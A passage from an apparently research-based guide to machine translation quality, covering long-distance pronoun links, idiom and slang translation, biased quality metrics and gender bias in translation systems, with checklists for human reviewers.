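The last row also shows that the measure can greatly overstate how far back a translator has to look. The program gives "him" a distance of 4 because it counts back to the character's first appearance, but a translator can tell from sentence 4 alone that "him" is John. The first appearance sometimes matters, for instance if it gave John's rank and the target language marks rank in its verbs. The measure also ignores later sentences. To translate sentence 3 into German, a translator needs to know whether the manager is a man or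 a woman, and that information comes in sentence 5.

Kim and colleagues checked the program against 80 documents in which people had marked what each expression refers to. The program overestimated the distance in only 0.8% of passages, so they treat a high score as proof that a passage needs distant context. However, the check also measured distance back to the most distant mention, so it shows that the program rarely reports a long chain of mentions where there is none, but not that a translator has to follow every chain to its start.

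By this measure, the WMT test sets contain little material with long links. In the 2024 set, news passages had an average distance of 9.7, social media posts 3.8 and fiction 52.8. In the English–Korean part used for the experiment below, 44.5% of passages scored 0, so a system could do well on them without using any earlier name or pronoun.

### Six LLMs and five kinds of context

The experiment used 59 of those documents, translated from English into Korean. Earlier sentences matter a lot in Korean because it has dropped subjects and polite verb endings. Each LLM received a passage with a draft machine translation and had to improve the draft. Kim and colleagues chose this task, called post-editing, to test whether the models used context, separately from how well they could translate from scratch.

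The six models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and HyperCLOVA X Seed Think 32B, which specializes in Korean. Each model did the task with five kinds of context. The table gives GPT-5.4's average input length in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that an LLM processes.

| Context | Tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 216 |
| The five preceding passages | 644 |
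| The five passages most similar in meaning | 730 |
| A description of the genre, the people and the level of formality | 347 |
| The whole document | 10,688 |

Four professional translators then ranked four versions of about 1,000 passages, three from LLMs and one that a professional had post-edited. Two of the translators judged each passage, giving the best version 4 points and the worst 1.

When a passage depended on text fewer than about ten sentences back, the raters often preferred LLM translations to the professional's. Beyond that, the professional's did better. At distances of 15 sentences or more, the human version scored an average of 0.35 points higher than the LLM version made with five preceding passages (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Below 15, the gap was 0.05 points and not statistically significant. The human advantage at long distances is clear but modest, since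 raters scored the human version higher in 60% of those passages.

XCOMET, an automatic metric, showed no significant difference between the same human and LLM versions at long distance. Its scores were also higher for versions made with the whole document than for those made with five preceding passages, whereas the raters preferred five passages at nearly every distance. Five preceding passages also did better than five similar ones and the written description. Supplying the whole document made the input more than 16 times as long for GPT-5.4.

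In a passage from a fantasy story, with a distance of 54, a character called Ivory uses the pronoun "they". An LLM mistranslated it as *geudeul*, the Korean pronoun for several people, with each of the five kinds of context. The professional translator avoided the problem by repeating Ivory's name, and also named Princess Kari where the English had only "their silent friend". But the translator wasn't consistent, and had called Ivory *geu*, which usually means "he", two passages earlier.

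The longest links are mostly in fiction, so the raters may have preferred the professional's style as well as the handling of distant names. The overall gap of 0.35 doesn't separate the two. The translators also worked on documents where the LLM versions differed most from each other. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.37 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

The human ratings cover only English to Korean. For English to Chinese, Kim and colleagues ran four of the models and used only automatic metrics, which again hardly changed with distance. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which an LLM writes out intermediate steps before answering. The results therefore don't show how well these models can identify who "they" refers to with reasoning switched on. Stronger models have also appeared since.

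### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

In October 2025, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) had tested that on shorter texts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* uses the English–French pairs by Bawden and colleagues. Each of 12 LLMs received two English sentences, a French translation of the first, and two candidate translations of the second, and had to choose the correct candidate. With one prompt, the model had to reason in steps, one of which was to find what the pronoun refers to. With three others, it only had to give the answer. The table shows accuracy on the half of the pronoun examples that the researchers had set aside while writing the prompts.

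| Model | Without the reasoning prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88–92% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 90–95% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88–91% | 84% |
| Phi-4 | 89–92% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 68–81% | 81% |

The 97% is far above the 72.5% that Bawden and colleagues reported for their best system. But the study's title overstates the results in this table, because only GPT-4o clearly gained from the prompt. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 did worse with it, and DeepSeek-R1 reasons by default whatever the prompt. There were only 100 examples, so the rise from 92% to 97% is a difference of about five examples.

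The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger when the models had to write the French sentence themselves. With reasoning, GPT-4o's BLEU score on the pronoun examples rose from 49 to 54 and Phi-4's from 43 to 49. Models that were already good tended to gain most, while weak ones such as Llama 3.2 got worse. However, GPT-4o's COMET score hardly changed, and neither metric specifically measures whether the pronoun is correct.

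The results don't contradict the Korean experiment. Here the antecedent was always in the previous sentence, the model had a French version of that sentence to match, and the prompt specified what kind of problem to look for. In the Korean study the links could span dozens of sentences, and nobody pointed them out. Neither study shows whether reasoning closes the gap when the antecedent is far away. Someone translating a novel or a long contract can only try a reasoning model on it and check the distant links.

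### When readers count the wrong number of people

A wrong pronoun can make readers think that the text has introduced another person. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, June 2026) tested this with 360 short English texts, each about one person. In one example, an architect thinks that her day is going well and is happy to discuss her career. If the second "her" becomes "his", the text seems to mention two people.

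Four LLMs translated the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the people in each translation. The researchers first tried using LLMs to count, but the answers changed with the wording of the prompt. Each cell in the table gives the COMET quality estimation score, followed by the share of translations in which the native speakers correctly counted one person.

| Model | Arabic | Russian | Romanian |
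|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 81.0 / 76.9% | 83.7 / 80.6% | 85.6 / 77.8% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 80.1 / 75.0% | 83.4 / 80.6% | 85.0 / 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.0 / 87.2% | 83.2 / 88.6% | 85.4 / 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 / 68.6% | 80.5 / 84.7% | 80.4 / 79.4% |

EuroLLM had the highest quality score in every language, but readers got the right count much more often from Gemma's translations. Llama had the lowest quality scores, yet readers still got the right count from its translations more often than from EuroLLM's in Russian and Romanian. The usual mistakes were a pronoun that changed gender and a noun that was masculine in one sentence and feminine in the next. Some of Llama's translations had such muddled grammar that readers couldn't decide on a number.

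The models were small, the texts were artificial, and the readers were volunteers from the researchers' own group, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading services. The lesson about metrics applies more widely, because every text had an obvious right answer and the model that preserved it best still did not get the best quality score. Mistakes about the number of people also matter outside the laboratory. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of asylum applications that officials rejected after a translation turned "I" into "we", making each application appear to cover several people.

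### Dropped subjects, names and terms

Chinese speakers can leave out pronouns, much as Korean and Japanese speakers drop subjects. *Challenges in Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation* (2023) tested 519 Chinese examples and found that context was particularly useful for supplying the omitted pronouns in English.

Ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words that the listener can fill in, also causes translation problems. An English answer like "She did" often needs a full verb in Russian, which the translator has to take from the question. Maruf and colleagues cite a study of English–Russian translation that traced 80% of inconsistencies to three causes: ellipsis, words such as "you" that depend on who is speaking, and failure to keep to the same vocabulary.

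Machine translation can spell a name inconsistently even when it's clear who the name refers to. In the Korean experiment, Prince Aquilo became Akillo, Akuillo or Akwillo, sometimes with two spellings in consecutive passages. Abbreviations can change too. Mohammed and colleagues also had LLM agents play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in two languages with a machine translator between them. The translator changed abbreviations, such as the codes for places on the map, in 2,216 cases. Games with more of these changes tended to have more failed moves, though the correlation was weak (0.32) and doesn't prove that the changes caused the failures.

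### Checking the links in a document

These findings suggest a way to check a document without rereading every line with equal care. It needs someone who can read both languages.

1. **List the links.** In the source text, mark every pronoun that refers to something, every name, and every technical term that appears more than once. If the source language drops subjects, mark the gaps too.
2. **Find each antecedent.** Note the sentence where the person or thing was last named and the sentence where it first appeared. If the source itself leaves the antecedent unclear, ask the writer.
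3. **Start with the farthest links.** Sort the list by the distance to the first mention and compare the two ends of each link in the translation.

Take a hospital's report on a faulty infusion pump, going from English into German. Part of the list might look like this:

| Word | First mention | Distance | What to check in the German |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the pump" (sentence 31) | "an infusion pump" (2) | 29 | Is it the same term, or could a reader think there were two devices? |
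| "Adams" (28) | "Nurse Kelly Adams" (3) | 25 | Is Adams still the same person, with the same spelling and gender? |
| "they" (19) | "the two technicians" (11) | 8 | Does it mean the technicians, or has it become the patients in sentence 17? |
| "it" (5) | "an infusion pump" (2), last named in sentence 4 | 3 | Does the pronoun match the noun that the translation used in sentence 4? |

Checking the last row requires knowing which German noun the translation uses for the pump. If it uses *die Pumpe*, "it" should be *sie*. If it uses *das Gerät*, "the device", then *es* is correct. A checker who knows only that the German word for "pump" is feminine would wrongly mark the second version as a mistake.

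A sample of pronouns that refer back to the previous sentence is also worth checking, because these are common. In ContraPro, 7,075 of the 12,000 antecedents were in the sentence just before the pronoun. If several pronouns in the sample are wrong, the system may have received the text one sentence at a time. Translating the document again with the surrounding text included is then quicker than correcting each pronoun by hand. The section on ways to reduce context errors discusses whether giving the system instructions also helps.

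## Idioms, slang, tone and forms of address

An idiom is a phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words. "He got cold feet right before the wedding" means that he backed out from nerves, but the literal Spanish version, *tuvo pies fríos*, means only that his feet were cold. Slang, sarcasm and forms of address cause similar trouble because translating them correctly requires knowing how people use the words as well as what each word means.

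### Why idioms come out word for word

Translation networks learn from matches that recur between two languages. In training data, "bucket" usually appears opposite the ordinary word for a bucket, while "kick the bucket", meaning to die, is rare. Translating each part in its usual way works for most sentences, so the network tends to do the same with idioms. To handle the idiom correctly, the network has to treat the phrase as a unit and use the context to determine which sense applies, since the phrase can also be literal.

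*The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) reports an experiment in which an English–Dutch network translated certain idioms correctly in ordinary sentences but word for word when they were placed among ten random nouns.

*Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) examined the internal workings of networks of this kind. The study used the Transformer, then the dominant design for NMT, to translate about 37,000 English sentences into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish. Each sentence contained one of 1,482 idioms, used either figuratively or literally. A program labelled a translation "word for word" if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's key words, such as "bucket".

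By this count, 76% to 82% of the figurative idioms were translated word for word, depending on the language. The method was crude because it would count a literal translation even if the target language had the same idiom, and it didn't check whether the remaining translations were correct.

The researchers then compared idioms that the network had paraphrased with literal phrases that it had translated word for word. In the encoder, which processes the source sentence, the words of a paraphrased idiom attended more to each other and less to the rest of the sentence. While producing the paraphrase, the decoder attended less to the idiom's noun and more to the marker at the end of the source sentence, which probably carries little information. Dankers and colleagues concluded that the encoder had grouped the idiom into one unit, and that the decoder then produced a stored phrase largely without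 using the individual source words.

To test whether this grouping mattered, they removed from the encoder's numbers the information that separated idioms the model would paraphrase from those it would translate literally. Between 27% (Swedish) and 40% (Spanish) of the paraphrases then became literal. In Danish, the translation of "across the board" in "absent across the board" changed from *over hele linjen* ("along the whole line") to *på tværs af bestyrelsen* ("across the board of directors"). However, removing information about word frequency had nearly as much effect, making 27% to 34% of the paraphrases literal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that correct idiom translations were easily disrupted than that the network handled idioms in one particular place.

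### Whether LLMs know what idioms mean

LLMs can identify the meanings of many more idioms. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs on 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. When asked to choose an idiom's figurative meaning from four options without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 95% of the time and GPT-5.2 89%.

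The main test put each idiom in a sentence and in a short conversation. Where possible, the researchers included contexts that used the phrase literally. The table shows how often the models chose the right meaning. The languages are grouped by how much digital text and support they have. Chinese, Japanese and Russian have the most, followed by Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic. The remaining twelve include Persian, Tamil, Yoruba and Moroccan Arabic.

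| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative / literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative / literal | Average of nine models, figurative / literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well resourced | 97% / 35% | 99% / 40% | 76% / 43% |
| Middle | 97% / 77% | 99% / 72% | 64% / 55% |
| Poorly resourced | 87% / 59% | 95% / 53% | 56% / 45% |

The leading models rarely missed a figurative meaning, even in low-resource languages. They did much worse when the phrase was meant literally, the reverse of the problem in 2022. An LLM with the same tendency when translating might render "kicked the bucket" as "died" when someone had actually kicked a bucket, though the study did not test translation.

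Some of the gap may come from the test. The researchers wrote the answer options to fit the conversations, so the "correct" literal option did not always match the separate sentence, especially in Japanese. The middle group's high scores are also partly due to its mix of examples, because none of its Vietnamese idioms had a literal use.

Giving the models conversations instead of single sentences raised their average accuracy from 54% to 59% overall, and from 47% to 54% in the poorly resourced languages. On a sample from nine languages, native speakers scored 94%. The best proprietary model for each language averaged 81% and the best open one 72%. In Yoruba, the best open model scored 23%, about the same as guessing, while the best proprietary model scored 89%.

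### Whether they can translate them

*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, October 2026) tested two different tasks, choosing an expression's meaning from a list and writing a translation that conveys it. It used idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco. For the translation task, 19 systems translated into English 423 isolated expressions and 1,801 short texts with figurative expressions in context. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored how well each translation kept the meaning, from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (perfect). Its scores correlated well with those of three native speakers on a sample of 380 translations (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

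| System | Expression alone | In context | In context, with six sample translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.13 | 3.82 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.96 | 3.68 | 4.23 |
| Atlas-Chat 27B, an open LLM for Arabic | 2.37 | 2.87 | 1.77 |
| NLLB 3.3B, an NMT system | 1.45 | 1.62 | not tested |

The first and last rows show how much better LLMs can be than an older NMT system on the same material. Literal translation was still GPT-4.1's main mistake. Of 100 sampled translations, 57 were correct, 43 had a literal translation and 7 changed the meaning in some other way (a translation could have more than one label). One Darija speaker describes a man who "buys fish in the sea", meaning that he pays for things that don't exist yet. GPT-4.1 wrote that he "buys fish while still at sea".

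The gains from context may be smaller in real use. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of the contexts after being told what the expression meant, so they may contain clearer clues than ordinary conversation. About a fifth of the texts in context came from other collections, so the expressions in the first two columns are not exactly the same.

In the understanding test, the models chose between a literal and a figurative translation. GPT-4.1 picked the figurative one 62% of the time in context, and 98% of the time after seeing six examples. Six examples can hardly have taught it hundreds of other expressions, so they probably showed it which kind of answer counted as correct. R'baiti and colleagues also suggest that some models that translated poorly could still recognise the right meaning, but they cite scores such as 56%, when guessing would give 50%.

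*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, January 2026) set a stricter test for Persian. It asked six LLMs for Persian idioms or proverbs with the same meanings as 200 English ones. Native speakers checked the answers.

| Model | Right expression | Real expression, wrong meaning | Literal or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 9% | 31% |
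| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 7.5% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 9% | 76% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.5% | 1.5% | 94% |

These percentages do not measure how often the models would mislead a Persian reader, because a plain explanation of an idiom's meaning could not count as correct, even though it often would be in an ordinary document. According to Dankers and colleagues, human translators most often paraphrase when the target language has no similar idiom. The models in both studies are also no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better.

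Invented idioms are a particular problem because they can sound genuine. Hosseini and colleagues also made up 200 Persian expressions, some by changing one word of a real proverb, such as replacing the moon with the sun in "The moon won't stay behind the clouds." DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the invented expressions as real when asked whether each was fake, but only 3.5% when asked whether each was real. A model that tends to answer "no" to either question would produce this pattern. GPT-4.1's answers varied less with the question, and it accepted 21.5% and 7.5%. The test contained no genuine expressions, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

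### Scores that favour the literal translation

Quality estimation can hide these mistakes or even reward them. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (October 2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 163 English sentences with idioms and gave each a deliberately literal translation and an idiomatic one. The target languages were Arabic, Chinese, French, Greek, Italian, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. For instance, "When pigs fly" had one French version about flying pigs and another about hens having teeth, which is the French idiom. They also combined the sentences into passages of two to five, for a total of 10,963 test items.

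Eleven metrics from the COMET and MetricX families and ten LLM judges scored the translations. For each scorer and language, Marmonier and colleagues divided the average score of the literal translations by that of the idiomatic ones. They inverted the ratio for MetricX, where a higher score means more errors. A ratio above 1 means the scorer favoured the literal translations. The table shows some of the results.

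| Scorer | Lowest and highest ratio | Languages where literal scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 2022 | 1.07–1.45 | 9 of 9 |
| MetricX-23 Large | 1.30–2.29 | 9 of 9 |
| MetricX-23 XXL | 0.88–1.72 | 8 of 9 |
| OLMo 3 32B (LLM) | 0.73–1.60 | 7 of 9 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.68–1.13 | 2 of 9 |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.37–0.77 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (LLM) | 0.28–0.49 | 0 of 9 |

Only three of the 21 scorers favoured the idiomatic translations in every language: the two larger versions of MetricX-24, and Gemma 4 31B. Larger and newer scorers generally did better, probably because recognising an idiom depends on having memorised it, but size alone was not enough. OLMo 3 32B is about as large as Gemma 4 31B but was not among the three, and its training covered other languages much less. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help either, and it raised the smallest Gemma 4 model's ratio in Greek from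 2.12 to 3.24.

A harder test used three-sentence passages in which zero, one, two or all three sentences were translated literally. A good scorer should rank the four versions from most to least idiomatic. Agreement was 1 for the correct order and around 0 for a random one. Gemma 4 31B scored above 0.9 in seven languages, and its lowest score was 0.72, in Greek. MetricX-24 XXL ranged from 0.96 in Russian to 0.36 in Arabic, so it could tell fully idiomatic passages from fully literal ones but often misjudged mixed passages.

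The study's scope was narrow. Seven of the nine languages had only 15 original sentences each, and the longer passages reused those sentences. English was always the source language, and the judges did not include proprietary models such as GPT or Claude. All the LLMs received a general request for a score, and a prompt that mentioned idioms might have produced better results.

Even so, the findings matter to anyone who selects translations by score. Suppose a program produces several Spanish versions of the wedding sentence and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the scorer favors literal translations, the program may discard the correct *se echó atrás*, "he backed out", and keep the literal *tuvo pies fríos*. A company that uses such scores to choose training data could make its next system more literal. Marmonier and colleagues warn that skilled human work could score below poor machine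 output, a serious risk for translators whose clients judge them by these scores. The same bias may help explain why a 2022 version of COMET's quality estimation scored human translators below every system on the Last Translation Benchmark.

A buyer can test a scorer with about twenty idioms from their own field, each with a literal and a good translation. If the literal versions often score higher, the score should not be used to choose between translations of that kind of text. Two measures described in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* check only the idiom's words. LitTER looks for words that would show a literal translation, such as *pies fríos* for "cold feet", and MWEScore compares the idiom's translation with known good ones. Someone must first supply the word lists for LitTER and the good translations for MWEScore.

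### Four failures and the knowledge they needed

The Last Translation Benchmark includes a Greek message about a power cut, a missed deadline and furious clients. It ends with *Kláf' ta Charálampe*, literally "Go cry, Charalambos". This is a fixed expression meaning that things have gone disastrously wrong, and the message involves nobody called Charalambos. The human translator wrote "It was a complete disaster". Zouhar and colleagues report that Google Translate produced "Claf' the Charalambe", while Cohere's Command A produced "It's all over, Charalampos". Gemma 4 used an English idiom, "Cry me a river", but that mocks the person complaining. A translator has to know the Greek phrase, although a careful reader might suspect a problem on seeing an unexplained man's name.

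Translating slang takes similar knowledge, but slang changes faster. In a French example from the benchmark, *mon pain*, literally "my bread", means "my crush". Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "my bread", and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "my boyfriend", which sounds natural but wrongly implies a relationship. A slang term can have several good translations, so a checker shouldn't accept only one. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) therefore lists alternatives for each term.

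The Korean example is a conversation at an apple shop. The seller calls the customer *halmeoni*, literally "grandmother", and takes 1,000 won off the price. Most of the systems wrote "Grandma", so an English reader would think the seller was haggling with a relative. Korean speakers use the word respectfully for elderly women they don't know, and the human translator wrote "ma'am". A translator needs to know this custom and notice that the two people are doing business. In a family conversation, "Grandma" could be right.

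*BanglaSocialBench* (2026) describes a custom similar to Korea's in Bangladesh, where kinship terms are an expected way to address strangers and using an older person's name can seem disrespectful. Japanese speakers, by contrast, often avoid naming the person they are addressing. They may also begin a request with a short apology or a modest phrase such as "Although I am still inexperienced", according to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025). A word-for-word English translation could make a confident professional sound unqualified. Tone also depends partly on grammar. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles in Korean verb endings, two of which are becoming less common.

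In the German example, a recorded speaker says *Na das hast du ja toll hingekriegt*, which literally praises someone for doing a great job, but the speaker means that they made a mess of it. Voxtral Small and Gemini 2.5 Flash both translated it as praise. Gemini 3.5 Flash translated it as "Well, you really messed that up", which gives the meaning but loses the sarcasm it had been instructed to keep. The human translation was "Well, you really made a great job of that, didn't you."

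Recognising the sarcasm requires hearing the speaker's tone of voice or knowing what went wrong. If a company translates a meeting from a transcript, the tone is already lost. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) concludes that size alone does not guarantee that a model will understand sarcasm, particularly when it depends on culture or context.

### Checking figurative and culturally specific text

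The check needs a fluent reader of the source language and a native speaker of the target language, who may be the same person.

1. Mark every idiom, slang term and joke in the source. Also mark family words and titles used to address people, names that appear only once, and praise in a situation that has gone badly.
2. Write down what each one means in plain words before reading the translation. A fluent translation can easily persuade a checker that the source meant the same thing.
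3. Have the native speaker read the translation without the source and mark anything odd. This will catch *pies fríos* but not a smooth mistake such as "Cry me a river".
4. Compare the marked phrases with the plain meanings. A simple paraphrase is fine unless the text depends on style. If the translation contains an unfamiliar idiom, look it up or ask a native speaker. An LLM may accept an invented one.
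5. Check phrases that look like idioms but are literal in this text.
6. Correct the mistakes, or give an LLM the plain meanings and have it translate the passage again. If the writer can still change the source, replacing the idiom with plain words is often easier, especially when the text is going into several languages.

Suppose an English memo is going into Spanish: "The supplier got cold feet on Monday. Great timing, as always. The warehouse staff have cold feet too, because the heating is off." The checker's notes might look like this:

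| Phrase | Meaning in this memo | Sign of a mistake in the Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "got cold feet" | The supplier backed out | *pies fríos* |
| "Great timing, as always" | A complaint about the supplier | It reads as sincere praise |
| "have cold feet too" | Their feet are cold | *se echaron atrás*, "they backed out" |

The word "too" links the two meanings in a small joke, and a correct Spanish translation will probably lose it. If the joke matters, the translator needs to know that. Otherwise the writer can delete "too".

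## When the source gives no gender and the system supplies one

The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". On 20 February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate both translated two Finnish sentences, one calling *hän* a doctor and the other a nurse, as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", according to *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025). Each translation is possible, but the Finnish fits a female doctor and a male nurse equally well, so the stereotyped genders came from the systems.

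### Complaints and Google's response

Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science, wrote in 2014 that translation software defaulted to masculine pronouns because "he" is more common on the web. She had invited Google and several language-processing experts to a workshop at Harvard, where they listened for about 20 minutes and then told her they could fix the problem.

For years, Google Translate did the same with Turkish, translating *O bir doktor* as "He is a doctor" and *O bir hemşire* as "She is a nurse," according to *AI Translation and Linguistic Colonialism* (2026), a talk to Turkish translators.

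Google Translate began showing both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries on 6 December 2018. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb quote Google's explanation of the earlier bias. The system had learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and gave only one answer per query, so it tended to give masculine translations for words like "strong" and "doctor", and feminine ones for "nurse" and "beautiful".

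The change reached Hungarian by August 2020, but it applied only when a single sentence was translated into English. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), Farkas and Németh tested longer text by entering six Hungarian sentences together, all beginning with the neutral pronoun *ő*. The English translation used "he" in the sentences about being a doctor, organising a conference and being strong, and "she" in those about being a babysitter, cooking and being beautiful.

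### Two early counts of "he" and "she"

Prates and colleagues ran one of the first large counts in 2018. They put 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics into sentences like "he/she is an engineer" in twelve languages that don't require a gendered pronoun, then used Google Translate to translate the sentences into English. The table shows some of the results. Its rows don't add up to 100% because many translations had no pronoun that a program could identify.

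| Source language | "She" | "He" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 3.8% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Finnish | 34.4% | 56.6% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 34.3% | 58.3% | 0% |
| Turkish | 2.7% | 62.8% | 18.7% |
| Basque | 0.4% | 5.5% | 58.6% |
| All twelve languages | 11.8% | 58.9% | 15.9% |

Averaged over occupations, women held 35.9% of these jobs in the United States, about three times the share of translations that used "she". This comparison somewhat overstates the gap because many translations contained neither "he" nor "she". Among those that contained one or the other, about 17% used "she".

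Women held 87.1% of healthcare support jobs, yet 43.8% of the translations for these jobs used "he" and 25.0% used "she". These figures are evidence against the explanation that the system was only reflecting men's dominance of certain jobs. One of the study's examples is weak, however. Its Hungarian word for "nurse", *ápolónő*, ends in *nő*, "woman", so "she" was correct.

Farkas and Németh pointed out a difficulty with any comparison of this kind. Suppose women hold 60% of the posts in some occupation. A system that always gives the same answer cannot write "she" 60% of the time. It can write "she" every time, which misrepresents the 40% who are men, or "he" every time, which misrepresents the 60% who are women. The fair comparison is with the better of these two choices:

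bias = (the system's error − the smallest possible error) ÷ the smallest possible error

If 60% of the workers in a job are women, a system that writes "she" scores (40 − 40) ÷ 40 = 0, and one that writes "he" scores (60 − 40) ÷ 40 = 0.5. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians were women, but Google Translate wrote "he", which scores (73 − 27) ÷ 27 = 1.7. The score grows very large when nearly everyone in a job is of one gender, so a few occupations can dominate an average. The highest score in the study was 173.

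In April 2020 the researchers translated sentences about 742 Hungarian occupations, leaving out job titles that reveal gender. They compared the pronouns in the translations with the majority gender in each job, according to the Hungarian census and US statistics. They also asked 1,000 Hungarian adults how masculine or feminine 100 of the jobs seemed.

| Standard | Wrong pronoun | "He" where "she" was expected | "She" where "he" was expected |
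|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% of jobs | 67% | 14% |
| US job statistics | 44% of jobs | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian opinion (100 jobs) | 20% of jobs | 50% | 4.5% |

The errors went both ways, but a job done mostly by women was far more likely to get the wrong pronoun. The translations also matched what people picture better than they matched the census. (The researchers put the mismatch with Hungarian job statistics at 30% when they made this comparison.)

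Small changes to the source sentence, such as starting it with a capital letter or dropping the Hungarian word for "a", sometimes changed the pronoun in the translation, so a screenshot of one sentence is poor evidence of how a system chooses pronouns.

### Where the lean comes from

The first cause is the training text. Men may appear in it more often than women, and some of it is old enough to describe a workforce that has since changed. Grammar adds to the imbalance because Spanish writers use *los investigadores* both for male researchers and for mixed groups, so masculine forms appear more often than references to men alone. A network trained on such text gives the masculine form a high probability even for a profession with many women.

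Rare feminine words have a further disadvantage because networks store common words whole but split rare ones into pieces. Savoldi and colleagues cite research that found more splitting and worse performance for feminine forms that were scarce in the training data.

Translating through English can add a gender that the source doesn't give. According to Prates and colleagues, in 2018 Google typically translated between two other languages by going through English. If the Turkish *O mutlu* ("he/she is happy") is translated into French this way, the English stage has to produce something like "He is happy", which the second stage correctly turns into *Il est heureux*. By then the system has lost the information that the Turkish left the gender open, so it has no basis for offering *Elle est heureuse* as well. Prates and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to such routes but did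 not test them.

The third cause is the way systems choose words. If the network gives "he" a probability of 0.6 in sentences about doctors, a system that always picks the more likely word will write "he" every time. The table shows this effect for four jobs, using invented probabilities.

| Job | Probability of "he" | "He" per 100 sentences, always taking the likelier word | "He" per 100 sentences, choosing at random by probability |
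|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.9 | 100 | about 90 |
| Lawyer | 0.7 | 100 | about 70 |
| Doctor | 0.6 | 100 | about 60 |
| Nurse | 0.2 | 0 | about 20 |
| All four | 0.6 on average | 75 | about 60 |

The share of "he" rises from 60% to 75% overall, and no nurses are translated as men. Even a slight bias in the training text can cause this. If women were 55% of doctors but the text made "he" slightly likelier, every doctor would still be translated as a man. Random choice keeps the proportions closer to those in the text, but it also keeps any bias the text had, and the same doctor may change gender from one request to the next.

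A masculine default and a stereotype can lead to different translations. Savoldi and colleagues tested this in August 2024 with two sentences, "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner". DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini translated both into Italian, German and French. The girl's partner was masculine in all 12 translations, which would fit the stereotype that couples consist of a man and a woman. But the boy's partner was also masculine in 10 of 12. The masculine default seems to have outweighed the stereotype, though two sentences can't establish how often that happens.

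### Results from 2025 and 2026

For *GENDEROUS* (2025), Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems wrote 510 English sentences that give no clue to a person's gender, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". Of the 30 occupations in the sentences, women dominate ten in the United States, men dominate ten, and the other ten fall in between. DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and a small open model, EuroLLM 9B, translated the sentences in February and March 2025. People then labelled each translation by gender.

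In Greek, German and Spanish, the masculine share averaged 77% for GPT-4o, 71% for Google Translate, 70% for DeepL and 66% for EuroLLM. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, thus had a higher masculine share than the two dedicated translation services. EuroLLM's figure is lower partly because the labellers could not count some of its mistakes as either gender.

Translations were masculine 87% to 93% of the time for occupations that men dominate and for those that neither gender dominates, whatever the adjective. The adjective made much difference only for occupations that women dominate, where "shy" and "pleasant" made a masculine translation less likely.

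Dutch looked much better, with 60% to 75% of translations neutral. This is mostly because of the language itself. Many Dutch job titles have no feminine form in common use, and the researchers counted a title as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it for people of any gender. GPT-4o labelled most of the same translations male, and its agreement with the human labels was only 0.09 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. The same Dutch translations could therefore be reported as mostly neutral or mostly male, depending on how the job titles are labelled.

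Thirty of the 510 sentences used "their", as in "The firefighter finished their work", and the researchers counted these separately. "Their" should have discouraged the systems from choosing a gender, but the share of neutral translations stayed at or near zero in Greek, German and Spanish. DeepL and Google Translate sometimes read "their" as plural, and one German translation referred to several firefighters. In Dutch, three of the four systems often added *zijn*, "his", to a sentence that could have stayed neutral.

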